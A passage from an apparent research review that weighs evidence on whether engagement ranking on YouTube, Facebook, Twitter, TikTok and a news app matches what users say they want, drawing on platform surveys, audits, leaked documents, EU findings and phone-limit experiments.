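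A rating for a single video also doesn't show whether people stayed longer than they wanted. Surveys about a whole visit come closer to measuring this. In 2023, YouTube asked people what had bothered them about their homepage that day, and the possible answers included too many clickbait videos and too few new topics.

In a September 2026 interview, Todd Beaupré said YouTube does not want to "just assume that all time is valuable", PPC Land reported. He said it uses surveys alongside watch time because some viewers wait for a payoff that never comes. A thumbnail showing golden light coming from a safe would produce many such viewers if the safe held only gas bills. Beaupré said the overall aim is long-term value, which YouTube judges by whether people return and feel that the service delivered. He added that time spent may matter more on a television, and that a like or dislike may reveal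 more on a phone, where it is easier to give.

Beaupré also described a case where surveys and behaviour conflict. Viewers tell YouTube that it recommends the same videos too often, but they sometimes click on a video they passed over earlier. The team tried showing each video to a person at most eight times, which could reduce the repetition but also lose some of those later clicks. He did not say how the experiment turned out.

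YouTube has not published the share of viewers who respond to its surveys, the share of all watch time that is valued, or the weight that survey answers carry in the ranking. The weight is the most important omission, because it determines whether a video that holds people for ten minutes but annoys most of them will rise or sink in the ranking. YouTube's public statements are compatible with either outcome.

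It is also unclear how the company uses the measure. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish between metrics used as a target for the whole company, as a team's goal over six to twelve months, as a test of whether to launch a change, and as a term in the ranking formula. A company-wide target could affect every project, while a small term in the formula might hardly change anyone's feed. When YouTube was planning a measure called "quality watch time", Fortune (2019) reported that the company used such metrics to guide most business and technical decisions, including pay, but had not yet settled how the new one would work.

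### Demotions that paid off late

In a long experiment on clickbait, Facebook gave a random group of users a feed with fewer of the adjustments that push low-quality posts down the ranking. Removing the adjustments for clickbait and for "ad farms", websites that exist mainly to show advertisements, had the biggest effects. After one month, the users in this group were more active by most measures and saw about 0.4% more posts. After two years, they were less active than people whose feeds still had the adjustments.

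Cunningham and colleagues say that experiments to decide whether to launch a change usually last one or two weeks. In an experiment that short, Facebook would probably have seen that demoting clickbait reduced activity. A team with a quarterly target might then have removed the demotion, and the resulting loss would have appeared long after anyone was looking for its cause.

YouTube reports something similar about "trashy" or tabloid-style videos, which it began to demote in about 2015. In John Doerr's book *Measure What Matters* (2018), which Cunningham and colleagues cite, Goodrow said that watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks but exceeded a comparison group's after three months. In his 2021 account, he said that watch time rose 0.5% over two and a half months, compared with placing no limits on such videos. The two accounts are compatible if the early loss soon became a gain. Goodrow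 gives no margin of error in either account and doesn't say whether the gain lasted.

These are the best published examples of engagement and quality aligning over time. They make sense, because people who keep clicking on rubbish come to expect rubbish and open the app less often. Workshop participants generally believed that many kinds of quality adjustment increase retention, the share of people who keep coming back. They also acknowledged other reasons to demote bad material, such as satisfying advertisers and regulators.

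But the examples concern material that disappoints people fairly quickly. A viewer who enjoys each video but goes to bed two hours late has no obvious reason to leave the platform. In both cases, people also used the platform more, which may or may not be what they wanted. The evidence would be much stronger if Facebook had reported that people with cleaner feeds were glad to spend longer on them.

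YouTube sometimes overrides surveys as well as clicks. Goodrow writes that people may be very satisfied with videos claiming that the Earth is flat, but that YouTube still does not want to recommend them. In 2019, it began demoting "borderline" videos, which come close to breaking its rules. Americans then spent 70% less time watching borderline videos recommended from channels they did not subscribe to. YouTube based this change on accuracy and harm, so the drop does not show that the feed moved closer to what the viewers of those videos wanted.

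### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In 2018, Facebook reorganised its feed around "meaningful social interactions", giving more weight to posts that people were likely to comment on, share or otherwise respond to. It still ranked posts by engagement, but emphasised active responses over passive viewing.

The effect on satisfaction was small. In one internal test, 0.5% more people reported the highest level of satisfaction under the new ranking. Other large surveys found little or no significant change in whether people liked their feed, found it relevant or saw posts from people who mattered to them. Facebook surveyed 100,000 people, some of whom it had kept on the old ranking for six months, and found no difference in general well-being.

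If half of the people surveyed had been in each group, the survey would have had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.02 standard deviations, which is tiny. Changing a user's own ranking therefore probably had little effect on the average user's well-being. But the change could still have affected everyone by altering what people posted. Publishers who learn that comments now bring more readers will write posts that provoke comments, and users on the old ranking will see those posts too. An experiment that compares individual users cannot detect an effect that reaches both groups.

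In 2021, Facebook reversed part of the policy when it stopped using predicted comments and shares to promote political posts. Two other platforms at the workshop said that they also ranked political and health posts differently. These decisions suggest that the companies themselves consider comments a poor sign of value on some subjects.

### Training Reels on survey answers

Meta now uses surveys to train the ranking of Reels, its short videos. According to *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026), the company shows a one-question survey in randomly chosen sessions, asking how well the video the person has just seen matches their interests. It adjusts the results for differences between people who answer and those who do not. Meta then trains a small model to predict the answers and uses the predictions to give videos a modest boost or move them down the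 feed.

Meta first used the survey to check its existing rules for inferring interests. When those rules classified a video as a match, the viewer agreed 48.3% of the time. The rules also missed more than half of the videos that viewers considered a match. The new model was right about 63.2% of the videos it classified as matches and found 66.1% of all matches.

In a test on more than 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.84% and total engagement rose by 5.2%. Two years earlier, Cunningham and colleagues wrote that they knew of no clear public evidence that ranking on such surveys helps retention, although several platforms had told them it did. Meta now reports gains in retention wherever it has used the model.

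These results support the view that a platform can please its users and increase engagement at the same time, but they have limits. A feed trained to do well on a survey should do better on that survey. The survey question is about interests, so a man trying to give up gambling could truthfully answer that a betting video matches his "a great deal". And a company is more likely to launch and write about a change that raises both measures than one that makes people happier but shortens their visits.

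A second study by Meta staff shows how much the choice of question matters. Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Retentive Relevance*, compared three questions on a large video feed in 18 countries: whether a video was worth the viewer's time, whether it matched their interests, and how likely they were to return to the platform for more posts like it. About 60,000 to 75,000 people answered each question. The researchers then predicted who would come back the next day.

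The model was right 78% of the time when it used only people's past behaviour. Adding their answers about returning raised this to 83%. Adding their answers about whether the video was worth their time left it at 78%, and adding those about interests raised it to 78.2%, which was not a significant improvement.

Knowing whether people thought a video was worth their time barely improved Meta's predictions of whether they would return the next day. This counts against the idea that a platform can safely use return visits instead of asking people whether videos were worth their time. The evidence is not decisive, because one good video may be too small a part of someone's experience to affect the next day, even if a feed full of good videos would bring people back over several months.

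The question about returning has a different weakness. A person who opens the app every morning out of habit and wishes they didn't could truthfully answer "very likely". The model already had 28 days of each person's history, which should account for some of this habit but probably not all of it. Agarwal and colleagues' proposal to rank by return visits has the same weakness.

Bakhshi and colleagues also ranked videos by predicted answers to the question about returning. In a 14-day test, "not interested" clicks fell by 2.6%, reports of bad content fell by 1.36%, and sessions per user rose by 0.03%. The researchers state that neither the next-day predictions nor the two-week test can show long-run value to users, and that their survey does not measure the effect of a whole session.

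### What leaks and lawsuits add

Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's founder, wrote in 2018 that people engage more with posts that come closer to breaking the rules, "even when they tell us afterwards they don't like the content". His statement directly acknowledges that engagement and stated preference can differ. Goodrow wrote in 2021 that YouTube had seen no evidence that borderline videos are more engaging on average, and that flat-earth videos, for example, get far fewer views than others. But views depend on how often YouTube recommends a video, and by then YouTube had been demoting borderline videos for two years. A more informative test would compare how people respond to each kind of video when YouTube shows them both equally often.

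Documents that Frances Haugen, a former employee, disclosed in 2021 mostly support Zuckerberg's statement. In an internal analysis from 2019, which Cunningham and colleagues cite, posts with higher predicted engagement were significantly more likely to score as low quality on Facebook's own system. In another, from 2020, the posts with the greatest reach were less likely than average to be called "good for the world" by users, and more likely to be called bad for it.

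Analyses like these can mislead if they include only posts that the feed showed. Suppose a feed shows a post only when its engagement and quality scores add up to at least 10. A post with a quality score of 2 then needs an engagement score of at least 8, while one with a quality score of 8 needs only 2. Among the posts people see, low quality will tend to accompany high engagement even if the two are unrelated across all posts. Cunningham and colleagues discuss this problem, but workshop participants still thought that engagement and quality were often negatively related across all posts, especially for political and health posts and for posts that spread through long chains of sharing.

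Asking whether a post is "good for the world" is also different from asking whether a person wanted to see it. Former Facebook employees have said that the company chose this wording because the answers matched its other measures of misinformation. Workshop participants noted that a platform can try different wordings until it finds an innocuous question whose answers justify a controversial demotion. A survey can therefore present the company's own view of quality as its users' preferences.

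Using people's negative reactions helped in some internal tests. According to a 2022 Facebook analysis, people used negative feedback buttons only about 0.5% as often as positive reaction buttons. Even so, when the company used this feedback to predict what each person would dislike, its measure of whether posts were worth people's time rose by 3.3%. YouTube has since removed one such signal, replacing the dislike button on Shorts with a heart in June 2026, according to PPC Land.

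Lawsuits in the United States over addictive design have exposed internal records about settings as well as ranking. Massachusetts sued Meta in 2023, and the case quotes a document about an option to hide the number of likes on posts. When the option was off by default, 0.72% of people switched it on, and when it was on by default, 35% left it on. This resembles the pension enrolment figures, where the default also determined what most people appeared to want. Meta therefore could not assume that the 99% who left likes visible had chosen to see them. The same case cites surveys in which young users called trying to change their notification settings "overwhelming".

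The state selected these documents to support its accusations, just as Meta and YouTube select what goes on their blogs. Some internal findings are also less damaging to Meta. For example, an Instagram study found that hiding likes reduced reports of people comparing themselves unfavourably with others by only 2% and had no effect on general well-being. The figures on defaults are convincing because they record what people did under two settings and do not depend on anyone's account of Meta's motives.

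### The European Commission's case against TikTok

The European Commission has gone further than the American documents by challenging the use of viewing time itself. Its cases fall under the Digital Services Act, an EU law that requires large platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create. In February 2026, it issued preliminary findings about the design of TikTok's app. *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports the Commission's finding that endless scrolling keeps rewarding people with new videos and could push them into "autopilot mode". In terms of Kleinberg and colleagues' model, the Commission was accusing TikTok of making viewers more likely to continue to the next video without deciding to.

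On 6 November, the European Commission issued further preliminary findings, this time on how TikTok ranks its "For You" feed. *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach* describes a "rabbit hole" effect: the more someone interacts with one kind of video, the more of it TikTok recommends, even when the subject is sadness, isolation or body image. Martin (2026), in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'*, reports that TikTok had identified some of these risks in its own assessments but, according to investigators, had not analysed them properly. Officials believed this was the first enforcement action anywhere against a major platform's engagement-based recommendations.

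The Commission wants TikTok to give more weight to explicit preferences, stop relying on viewing time and make its controls easier to reach, according to *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules* (Chan, 2026). The Commission also concluded that the "not interested" button does little to reduce how often harmful videos appear. If so, TikTok does not respond to those clicks in the way Shirali's model assumes a platform will.

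TikTok calls the November findings "fundamentally inaccurate" and says it gives people direct control over what they see. It had called the February findings "categorically false". Both sets are still preliminary, and TikTok can reply to the evidence before the Commission decides. A final decision against it could bring a fine of up to 6% of annual revenue. Dittmer (2026), in *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media*, argues that the case will change little unless it leads to binding rules on design. She cites Amnesty International research in which the feed led children who watched videos about mental health towards depressive and suicidal material. A finding about vulnerable teenagers would not show that viewing time is a poor measure of what most adults want.

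The Commission's remedy would also be hard to carry out. On most platforms, at most a few per cent of people use any control over ranking other than following accounts, so explicit preferences are scarce. TikTok could survey some people and predict everyone else's answers, as Meta does. But Meta's survey model uses the main ranking model's predictions of behaviour as inputs. If TikTok copied this design, viewing time would still affect what people see, and the Commission would have to decide whether that counts as relying on viewing time.

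## Audits that ask people about what they were shown

Platforms choose which of their survey results to publish. Outside researchers can collect their own ratings by saving the posts that two different feeds would show the same person and asking that person to rate both sets. This is one kind of algorithmic audit, a test of what a platform's software does in practice.

### Twenty posts from two feeds

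*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) reports an audit of this kind, conducted on Twitter (now X) in February 2023. Around then, Twitter's ranking model predicted ten kinds of engagement with each post, such as replying, reposting, watching a video in it or lingering on it for two minutes.

The researchers recruited 806 American adults who used Twitter at least a few times a week and followed at least 50 accounts. Participants installed a browser extension that hid the page while it saved the first ten posts in their engagement-ranked feed. At the same moment, the researchers collected the first ten posts from each person's reverse-chronological feed, which shows the newest posts from the accounts a person follows.

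Participants then saw all the posts in random order, without labels showing which feed each came from. For each post, they answered yes, no or indifferent when asked whether they wanted to be shown tweets like it when they used Twitter. They also rated how angry, sad, anxious or happy the author seemed and how the post made them feel, and answered further questions about political posts. People could take part up to four times, and they completed 1,730 surveys in total. Immorlica and colleagues later used these data to look for a link between quality and gaming.

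The chronological feed controls for whom people follow. Earlier studies had found that emotional posts get more engagement, but that could be because people choose to follow emotional accounts. Researchers had faced the same problem on YouTube. Many people suspected that its recommendations led viewers to extreme channels, but later studies found that viewers often arrived through subscriptions and links from other sites. If Twitter's ranked feed shows angrier posts than the newest ones from the accounts a person follows, that person's choice of accounts cannot fully explain the difference.

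A feed that favors angry posts could still reflect what its users want. Someone may follow a journalist mainly for her furious posts and have no way to tell Twitter to leave out the others. The ranking model would then be selecting the posts that person would have picked by hand. To rule this out, the researchers needed to ask people about each post.

### What people said they wanted

If engagement were a good guide to what people say they want, they should clearly prefer the ranked posts. These were their answers, as given in the supplement by Milli and colleagues:

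| Wanted to see posts like this? | Chronological feed | Ranked feed |
|---|---|---|
| All posts: yes | 62.6% | 64.8% |
| All posts: indifferent | 24.0% | 21.9% |
| All posts: no | 13.4% | 13.3% |
| Political posts: yes | 59.8% | 55.7% |
| Political posts: indifferent | 24.0% | 22.4% |
| Political posts: no | 16.2% | 22.0% |

Overall, people rated the ranked posts 0.06 standard deviations higher than the chronological ones. The researchers counted a yes as 1, indifference as 0 and a no as −1, and averaged each person's answers for each feed. The averages for the chronological feed had a standard deviation of about 0.36 across people, and the ranked feed raised the average by about 0.023. A reader would have to go through about 46 ranked posts to find one more wanted post than in the same number of chronological ones.

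Although people rated the ranked feed slightly higher overall, they rated its political posts 0.18 SD lower than those in the other feed, which works out at about one extra unwanted post in every 17. The two feeds contained similar numbers of political posts, so the ranking must have improved the selection of everything else.

Twitter's own experiments had shown that people spend more time on the platform with the ranked feed, yet the audit found that the ranking hardly changed how many posts people said they wanted. They wanted nearly two-thirds of the posts it selected, so the feed wasn't full of things they disliked.

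The chronological feed is also a low standard for a ranking model that knows people's tastes, because it favours whoever posts most often. The news agency Reuters appeared 532 times in participants' chronological feeds and only 14 times in their ranked ones.

### Anger and hostility

The two feeds differed far more in tone. Authors in the ranked feed seemed angrier by 0.47 SD, and 26% of its posts expressed some anger, compared with 18% in the chronological feed. Among political posts alone, the difference in anger was 0.75 SD. Hostility towards the other political side was 0.24 SD higher in the ranked feed, and appeared in 44% of its political posts, compared with 37% in the chronological feed.

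Readers felt angrier after the ranked posts, by 0.27 SD, and slightly sadder and more anxious. They also felt happier, by 0.12 SD. The researchers had predicted more happiness but less anger, sadness and anxiety, on the theory that a platform would try to please people so that they return. This was the only one of their five main predictions that failed. The ranked posts also left people feeling worse about the opposing political side, by 0.17 SD.

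A separate study from early 2023, *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems*, found that posts nobody had liked appeared 88% less often than they would have without the ranking. The ranking boosted posts with middling like rates the most, and it boosted posts with very high repost rates less than posts with lower repost rates.

### A feed ordered by people's answers

Milli and colleagues then used the answers to simulate a different feed. They took the twenty or so posts each person had rated and kept the ten with the best answers, choosing at random between ties. In a second version, they subtracted half a point from posts that were hostile to the other political side. That is too little to put a post someone wanted below one they were indifferent to, so it mostly just breaks ties. The table compares each feed with the chronological one, in standard deviations:

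| | Ranked by engagement | Ranked by answers | Ranked by answers, hostile posts lose ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| People want the posts | 0.06 | 1.11 | 1.12 |
| Author seems angry | 0.47 | 0.11 | −0.06 |
| Reader feels angry | 0.27 | 0.10 | −0.04 |
| Reader feels happy | 0.12 | 0.44 | 0.49 |
| Hostility between sides | 0.24 | 0.05 | −0.25 |

The first row shows that the engagement ranking achieved only about 6% of the possible improvement. This comparison is too harsh because the simulation picked the posts after seeing people's answers, so it would have scored well even if they had answered at random. A real platform has to predict the answers and would do much worse.

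The other rows are more informative because they measure things the simulation did not select for. Ranking by people's answers removed most of the extra anger, although the resulting feed still contained a little more anger than the chronological feed. People evidently want some angry posts, but fewer than the engagement ranking gives them.

Ranking by answers also showed people fewer posts from the other political side. Nearly all of the fall in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side made up 34% of political posts under the engagement ranking and 33% under the ranking by answers. The tie-breaking rule halved that share to 17% and left people just as satisfied. People often said yes to more posts than the ten places could hold, so the rule could replace a hostile post with another they also wanted.

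A feed that gives people what they say they want may therefore be more one-sided than one that learns from their clicks. Whether that is a fault depends on whether a feed should serve public debate or give readers what they prefer after thinking about it, which may still include attacks on the other party.

### Quick and considered choices on Facebook

In *Automating Automaticity*, Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023) studied which kinds of behaviour are most likely to mislead a ranking model. They argue that people favour their own group more when they choose quickly, and that a model trained on quick choices will reproduce this bias.

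They first tested the idea with films. In one experiment, 981 people each chose four films from a list, and every film came with a recommendation from a stranger. The researchers randomly gave each stranger a name that suggested a particular race and gender. They told half of the participants that 15 minutes was plenty of time. They gave the others five minutes, warned them that this was short, and showed them a clock that counted down in milliseconds.

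The unhurried group chose films recommended by someone of their own race and gender 1.4 percentage points more often than other films, and the rushed group 3.1 points more often. The researchers then trained one ranking model on each group's choices. The model trained on rushed choices ranked own-group recommendations 2.7 places higher than others, and the other model ranked them about one place higher. A ranking can magnify a small bias because it has to order films even when their predicted chances of being chosen are almost the same, so a tiny effect of the recommender's name can decide which comes first.

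A second experiment, with 753 white men, fits the theory less well. Neither group clearly preferred their own kind, and the estimated preference was slightly smaller in the rushed group. The model trained on rushed choices was still more biased than the other model, but this cannot be because the rushed choices were more biased.

The researchers then audited Facebook. In video calls, 662 American users shared their screens and rated each post from a friend among the first 60 items in their News Feed. The ratings ran from 1 ("can skip") to 7 for posts they definitely wanted to see. An interviewer noted each friend's apparent race. Posts that users wanted to see more tended to appear higher, but among posts they wanted to see equally, those from friends of their own race appeared 1.19 places higher.

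That is a small shift in a list of 60, but wanting a post had a small effect too. Own-race posts in the bottom quarter of people's ratings appeared above other posts from the next quarter up, so moving up a quarter in the ratings seems to have raised a post by little more than one place. People's wishes may have had a stronger effect on which posts the News Feed included, but this comparison cannot show that.

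Facebook also suggests new friends in a list called People You May Know. In a survey of 300 people, users said they decide more carefully whether to add a friend than whether to react to a post. When 436 of the audit's participants went through these suggestions, the researchers detected no racial bias in the order. They also studied 200 Hindu and Muslim users in India. Posts by people of the user's own religion appeared 1.11 places higher in the News Feed. The researchers again found no clear bias in friend suggestions, though that estimate was imprecise.

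The theory predicts this pattern, but the two lists differ in more than how quickly people decide. The researchers also asked how familiar each suggested friend was, instead of how much the person wanted to add them.

In a smaller comparison, with 104 people, the mix of posts in the News Feed fell between what people said they wanted and what they engaged with. Friends of the user's own race wrote 45% of the ten posts that people rated highest, 51% of the first ten that the feed showed, and 60% of the last ten that people had reacted to or commented on.

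### Why the two audits disagree about groups

Ranking by people's answers would have shown Facebook users more posts from outside their own group, but it showed Twitter users fewer. Milli and colleagues suggest that the results differ because their Twitter study defined groups by politics, while Agan and colleagues' Facebook study used race and religion. A white user may be dismayed to learn that her reactions led to her seeing fewer posts from her Black friends, yet deliberately want fewer posts from the party she votes against.

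People may also scroll past posts from friends of another race slightly more often without noticing, but stop to argue with political opponents. A model that learns from these quick reactions will show fewer of the friends' posts and more of the opponents'. On Twitter, right-leaning posts made up 8% of the political posts in left-leaning users' chronological feeds and 16% in their ranked feeds. For right-leaning users, the share of left-leaning posts was 21% in both.

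Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, found some support for this account. In autumn 2024, they collected the feeds of 715 American users of X and compared the values expressed in the posts, such as caring or tradition, with the values each user professed. Posts from accounts people followed tended to match their values, with a rank correlation of 0.30. Among those posts, the values that the ranking promoted had a correlation of −0.15 with the users' own.

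People's likes and reposts matched their values fairly well, with correlations between 0.22 and 0.41. Their replies did not, with correlations of −0.07 for Democrats and 0.06 for Republicans. People often reply to disagree. According to code that Twitter published in 2023, its ranking could give a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like, which would train the model to find posts that people object to. However, the evidence about replies is thin, because they made up fewer than 7% of the 961 likes, reposts and replies collected from 149 people. Epstein and colleagues say that the explanation still needs a causal test.

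### Flattery, samples and a changing platform

People may give answers that make them look good. Twitter users might have said they didn't want angry political posts that they secretly enjoy. Mixing the two feeds would not remove this bias, because the ranked feed contained more of these posts, so insincere answers would lower its ratings more. But the same people said they wanted posts attacking the other side, which is an odd thing to admit if they were trying to seem high-minded, though less odd if they think such attacks are admirable.

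The two audits may also disagree because participants gave answers that made them look good, since people are more embarrassed by racial bias than by political bias. Agan and colleagues reply that participants did not know the study was about race. They asked 50 participants to guess its purpose, and none mentioned race. To hide a bias, a participant would have had to keep a mental tally of ratings by race over dozens of posts.

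In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) asked 20 young Americans to design a news feed for an invented person instead of themselves. Participants chose more reliable sources than a feed built for engagement did, and considered the result more satisfying. But people may be even more high-minded when choosing for someone else. The researchers also left out people whose stated and actual choices agreed, so the study cannot show how common a gap between the two is.

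The three possible answers in the Twitter audit also don't record how much someone likes a post. Someone who says yes to ten mildly pleasant posts gives that feed the highest possible score. A feed with two posts they love and eight they feel neutral about scores only 0.2, though they might well prefer it. If engagement ranking is good at finding the occasional post that someone loves, this method would miss much of the benefit.

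The sample was also unusual because participants did paid online tasks and were willing to install a browser extension. About 53% were under 35, compared with 33% of Twitter users in a national survey, and 56% were Democrats, compared with 43%. Epstein and colleagues matched their participants to the population by ethnicity, gender and party, and found a larger mismatch for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04). In a repeat of the study, the figure for Republicans was slightly positive. The Twitter audit may therefore overstate how much a typical user disliked the ranked political posts.

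The audit's simulated feed chose from only about twenty posts, half of them picked by the engagement ranking. People may have rejected posts from the other side because the ones available were rude. A platform with thousands of posts to choose from might find polite ones that people would accept.

The audit also took its snapshots of each feed during one unusual month. Elon Musk, who had bought Twitter the previous autumn, wrote 1,387 of the posts in participants' ranked feeds, about 8% of the total, and 151 of those in their chronological feeds. The newsletter Platformer reported at the time that Twitter had changed its code to promote his posts, which Musk denied. If the report was right, some of the posts people rated were in their ranked feeds because the owner wanted them there, rather than because they were predicted to get engagement.

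Over time, the ranking also influences the chronological feed that the audit compares it with. People follow accounts that the ranked feed has shown them, and authors learn to write what it ranks highly. Both effects would make the chronological feed more like the ranked one, so the audit may understate how much engagement ranking changes what people see.

X has changed a lot since February 2023. Work by Epstein and colleagues suggests that the mismatch persisted until at least late 2024, but they compared posts with people's general values instead of asking whether people wanted to see each post. The two can differ, since a person who values kindness may still want to read about a war.

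### Stated interests and clicks in a news app

Park (2026), in *When Exposure Is Not Attention*, compared three records from a mobile news app: the interests users had selected, the articles the app recommended and the articles they opened. The audit covers 1,583 user profiles and 17,512 clicks from the first half of 2026.

For 77% of users with enough data, the category they clicked on most was among their stated interests. Some categories are so popular that the figure was still 62% when Park gave each person someone else's list of interests. Stated interests matched the rest of what people read less closely. The average overlap between a person's interests and their three most-clicked categories was 0.23, where 1 would mean identical lists, compared with 0.16 when Park swapped the lists of interests.

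The personalised recommendations also accounted for few of the clicks. Where a recommendation list existed for the same day, it contained 11.3% of the articles people opened, compared with 9.1% expected by chance. About two-thirds of all clicks came from headline sections of the app, so what users read is a poor measure of its recommendations.

Recommended articles were more varied than the ones people opened. The largest category made up 37% of recommendations but 69% of clicks. Part of this gap arises because people open fewer articles than they are recommended, and a few articles can cover only a few subjects. Park therefore compared equal numbers of recommendations and clicks for 251 users with fuller records. The largest category's share was still about 7 percentage points higher among the clicks.

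None of this shows that people clicked against their better judgement. Someone who selected science and travel may open ten articles about an election because it is happening at the time. The app kept only the current version of each profile, so the interests listed may not be the ones people had selected when they clicked. It recorded that they opened an article, but not whether they read it or were glad they had.

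The results are relevant to the European Commission's wish that TikTok rely more on explicit preferences, because a list of favourite subjects is a poor predictor of which articles a person will open. A critic of engagement ranking could reply that predicting clicks is the wrong test. Park's data can't be used to assess that objection because they contain no ratings of the articles.

### Few ratings of the videos people watch

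Few independent studies have tested watch time the way Milli and colleagues tested Twitter's ranking. YouTube and Meta survey viewers about individual videos but don't publish most of the results. Recent outside research on TikTok and YouTube has usually recorded either what people watched or what they thought of it, and rarely both for the same video.

The closest match is *Counting How the Seconds Count* (Masood, Kannan and colleagues, 2025), in which 68 people watched their own TikTok feeds for two ten-minute sessions and rated the quality of the content. In one session, the researchers secretly removed a few videos at random, and people's experience quickly got worse. TikTok's ordering therefore seems to add something viewers value. Viewers also gave higher ratings when the topics varied. But the ratings covered whole sessions, so they cannot show whether people thought more highly of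 the videos they watched longest.

*Before You Scroll Again* (2026) comes closer to studying overstaying. The researchers used phone and smartwatch data to predict which social media sessions people would regret, including sessions on TikTok and YouTube. The study had only 21 participants, mostly students, and it again dealt with whole sessions. People may regret a session because of one awful video or because they stayed up too late watching good ones.

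Some audits of TikTok use accounts that researchers create. *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (2026) gave each account a set of interests by watching videos on a chosen topic, then recorded its recommendations for 15 days. This method can show how a feed responds to behaviour, but there is no real viewer whose preferences can be compared with the feed.

*When 'For You' Isn't For You* (2026) tested how well people can steer TikTok away from a topic. Both skipping videos and pressing "Not interested" reduced the number of videos on that topic, and the button usually worked better. This is more encouraging than the European Commission's preliminary finding that the button does little to reduce harmful videos. Both findings may be right, since the button could work for cookery videos and still fail for self-harm videos. Neither finding shows how many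 people want to change their feed.

The Chinese video app Kuaishou has released records that combine watch time with viewers' complaints. According to *You Don't Bring Me Flowers* (2025), about 29% of users gave negative feedback on at least one video in a month. The users selected for further analysis watched an average of 7,417 videos each in that time. Most people mildly disappointed by a ten-second video presumably just swipe to the next one, so the lack of a complaint is poor evidence of satisfaction. YouTube Regrets, a similar collection for YouTube, is public only as totals, so researchers cannot compare each person's complaints with the rest of their viewing.

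Researchers can also ask people to donate their viewing histories, which European law entitles them to request from TikTok. *Studying Behavioral Addiction by Combining Surveys and Digital Traces* (2025) linked 4.2 million video views to survey answers about addictive use. Of the 1,590 people surveyed, 430 signed up to donate their data, but 203 of those never did. An audit that also asked donors to rate a random sample of the videos they had watched could directly test whether watch time matches what viewers want, but researchers would have to show that donors resembled the people who didn't donate.

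## Experiments that change the feed or limit its use

Someone who distrusts survey answers has more reason to believe people who lock themselves out of an app, or pay to keep the option of doing so. A person who sets a limit on Monday that closes YouTube on Tuesday evening has made two conflicting choices, so the hours they used to watch can't fully show what they wanted. Viewing hours are also an incomplete measure of what people want if they turn out to be better off with a different feed.

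Experiments that change the feed or limit its use come closer than ratings or viewing records to testing whether viewers want what holds their attention. But if someone sets a limit and then watches past it, the conflict doesn't show which choice they would stand by. People set limits when they feel optimistic, so it also matters whether they keep them and are glad they did.

### Limits people set for themselves

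*Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021) reports an experiment that ran from March to July 2020. The researchers recruited American adults through Facebook and Instagram advertisements that did not mention phones or social media, and analysed the results for 1,933 of them. Participants installed Phone Dashboard, an Android app made for the study that checked every five seconds which app was on the screen. The study focused on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. Participants initially averaged 153 minutes a day on these six, out of 333 minutes on their phones. More than half said they used their phones too much, and almost nobody said too little.

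The researchers gave a random 60% of participants a tool for setting a daily time limit on any app. A new limit took effect the next day, so people had to choose it in advance. When the time ran out, the app closed. Most people could "snooze" the limit to get more time, though some had to wait up to 20 minutes first. The rest had no snooze button. About 4% of the group switched the limits off for good.

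Setting a limit was optional and unrewarded, but 89% of people with the tool set at least one tight enough to have cut their earlier use, and 78% still had such a limit more than three weeks after the final survey. Over 12 weeks, the group with the tool used the six apps for 22 minutes a day less than the group without it, a 16% reduction. If everyone had obeyed their limits, total use across all apps would have fallen by about 53 minutes a day. The actual reduction was smaller mainly because people snoozed their limits.

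Phone Dashboard would record a snooze the same way whether someone gave in or found a good video and realised the limit was too strict. About 12 of the 22 minutes saved moved to other apps on the phone, where people were less likely to have set limits, so some of that time went into other scrolling. Perhaps a few more minutes moved to tablets and computers.

The researchers then measured how much people valued the tool by having them choose repeatedly between keeping the limits for another three weeks and giving them up for money. The amounts ranged from $20 down to slightly below zero. A computer carried out one of these choices for a few participants, so everyone had a reason to answer honestly. On average, people would give up $4.20 to keep the tool. About 58% would give up at least some money, and 20% would give up more than $10.

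Someone who expects to stop using their phone when they want to has no reason to pay for a tool that can only block it, so paying for one is good evidence that people's plans conflict with what they later do. But the surveys led participants, who hadn't sought out the tool, step by step through setting limits that matched the screen time they called ideal. Allcott and colleagues expect that simply offering the tool would have had less effect.

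Only 5% of recruits already used an app to limit their phone use, and the researchers excluded them from the experiment. That share is oddly low if so many people value limits. The limits built into phones are easy to override, and people may not know about the alternatives. The volunteers may also have been unusually keen to limit their use, or the wasted time may not bother most people enough for them to act.

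### Paying people to cut down

Allcott and colleagues independently chose a quarter of participants to be paid for using the six apps less over 20 days. These participants could earn $50 for each hour they cut from their average daily use, up to $150. That works out at $2.50 for each hour they gave up. They cut their use by 56 minutes a day, or 39%, and did not detectably switch to other apps on their phones.

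This shows that some of the time was worth little to people, whatever had drawn them to it. It doesn't prove that they acted on impulse, since anyone might sell a mildly amusing hour for a fair payment. A ranking that adds up minutes gives these low-value hours the same weight as hours that nobody would have sold.

After the payments stopped, the group still used the apps less than the others did, by 19 minutes a day over the next three weeks and 12 minutes a day over the three weeks after that. Cutting back had made it easier to keep use low, so part of the use a platform records this month results from what people did last month. Such a habit is not necessarily bad, because people also come back to an app after learning how to use it or finding friends there.

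Before the payments began, participants also chose between the bonus and a fixed sum. When asked how they decided, 24% said they wanted an incentive to use their phones less, even though it might earn them less money.

### How the estimate of 31% arises

Allcott and colleagues combine the two treatments to estimate how much use comes from self-control problems, meaning use beyond what people would have chosen in advance. In their model, people in the moment act as if each hour on the apps were worth an extra amount, which the researchers call temptation. They estimate this amount in dollars by comparing the limits with the payment.

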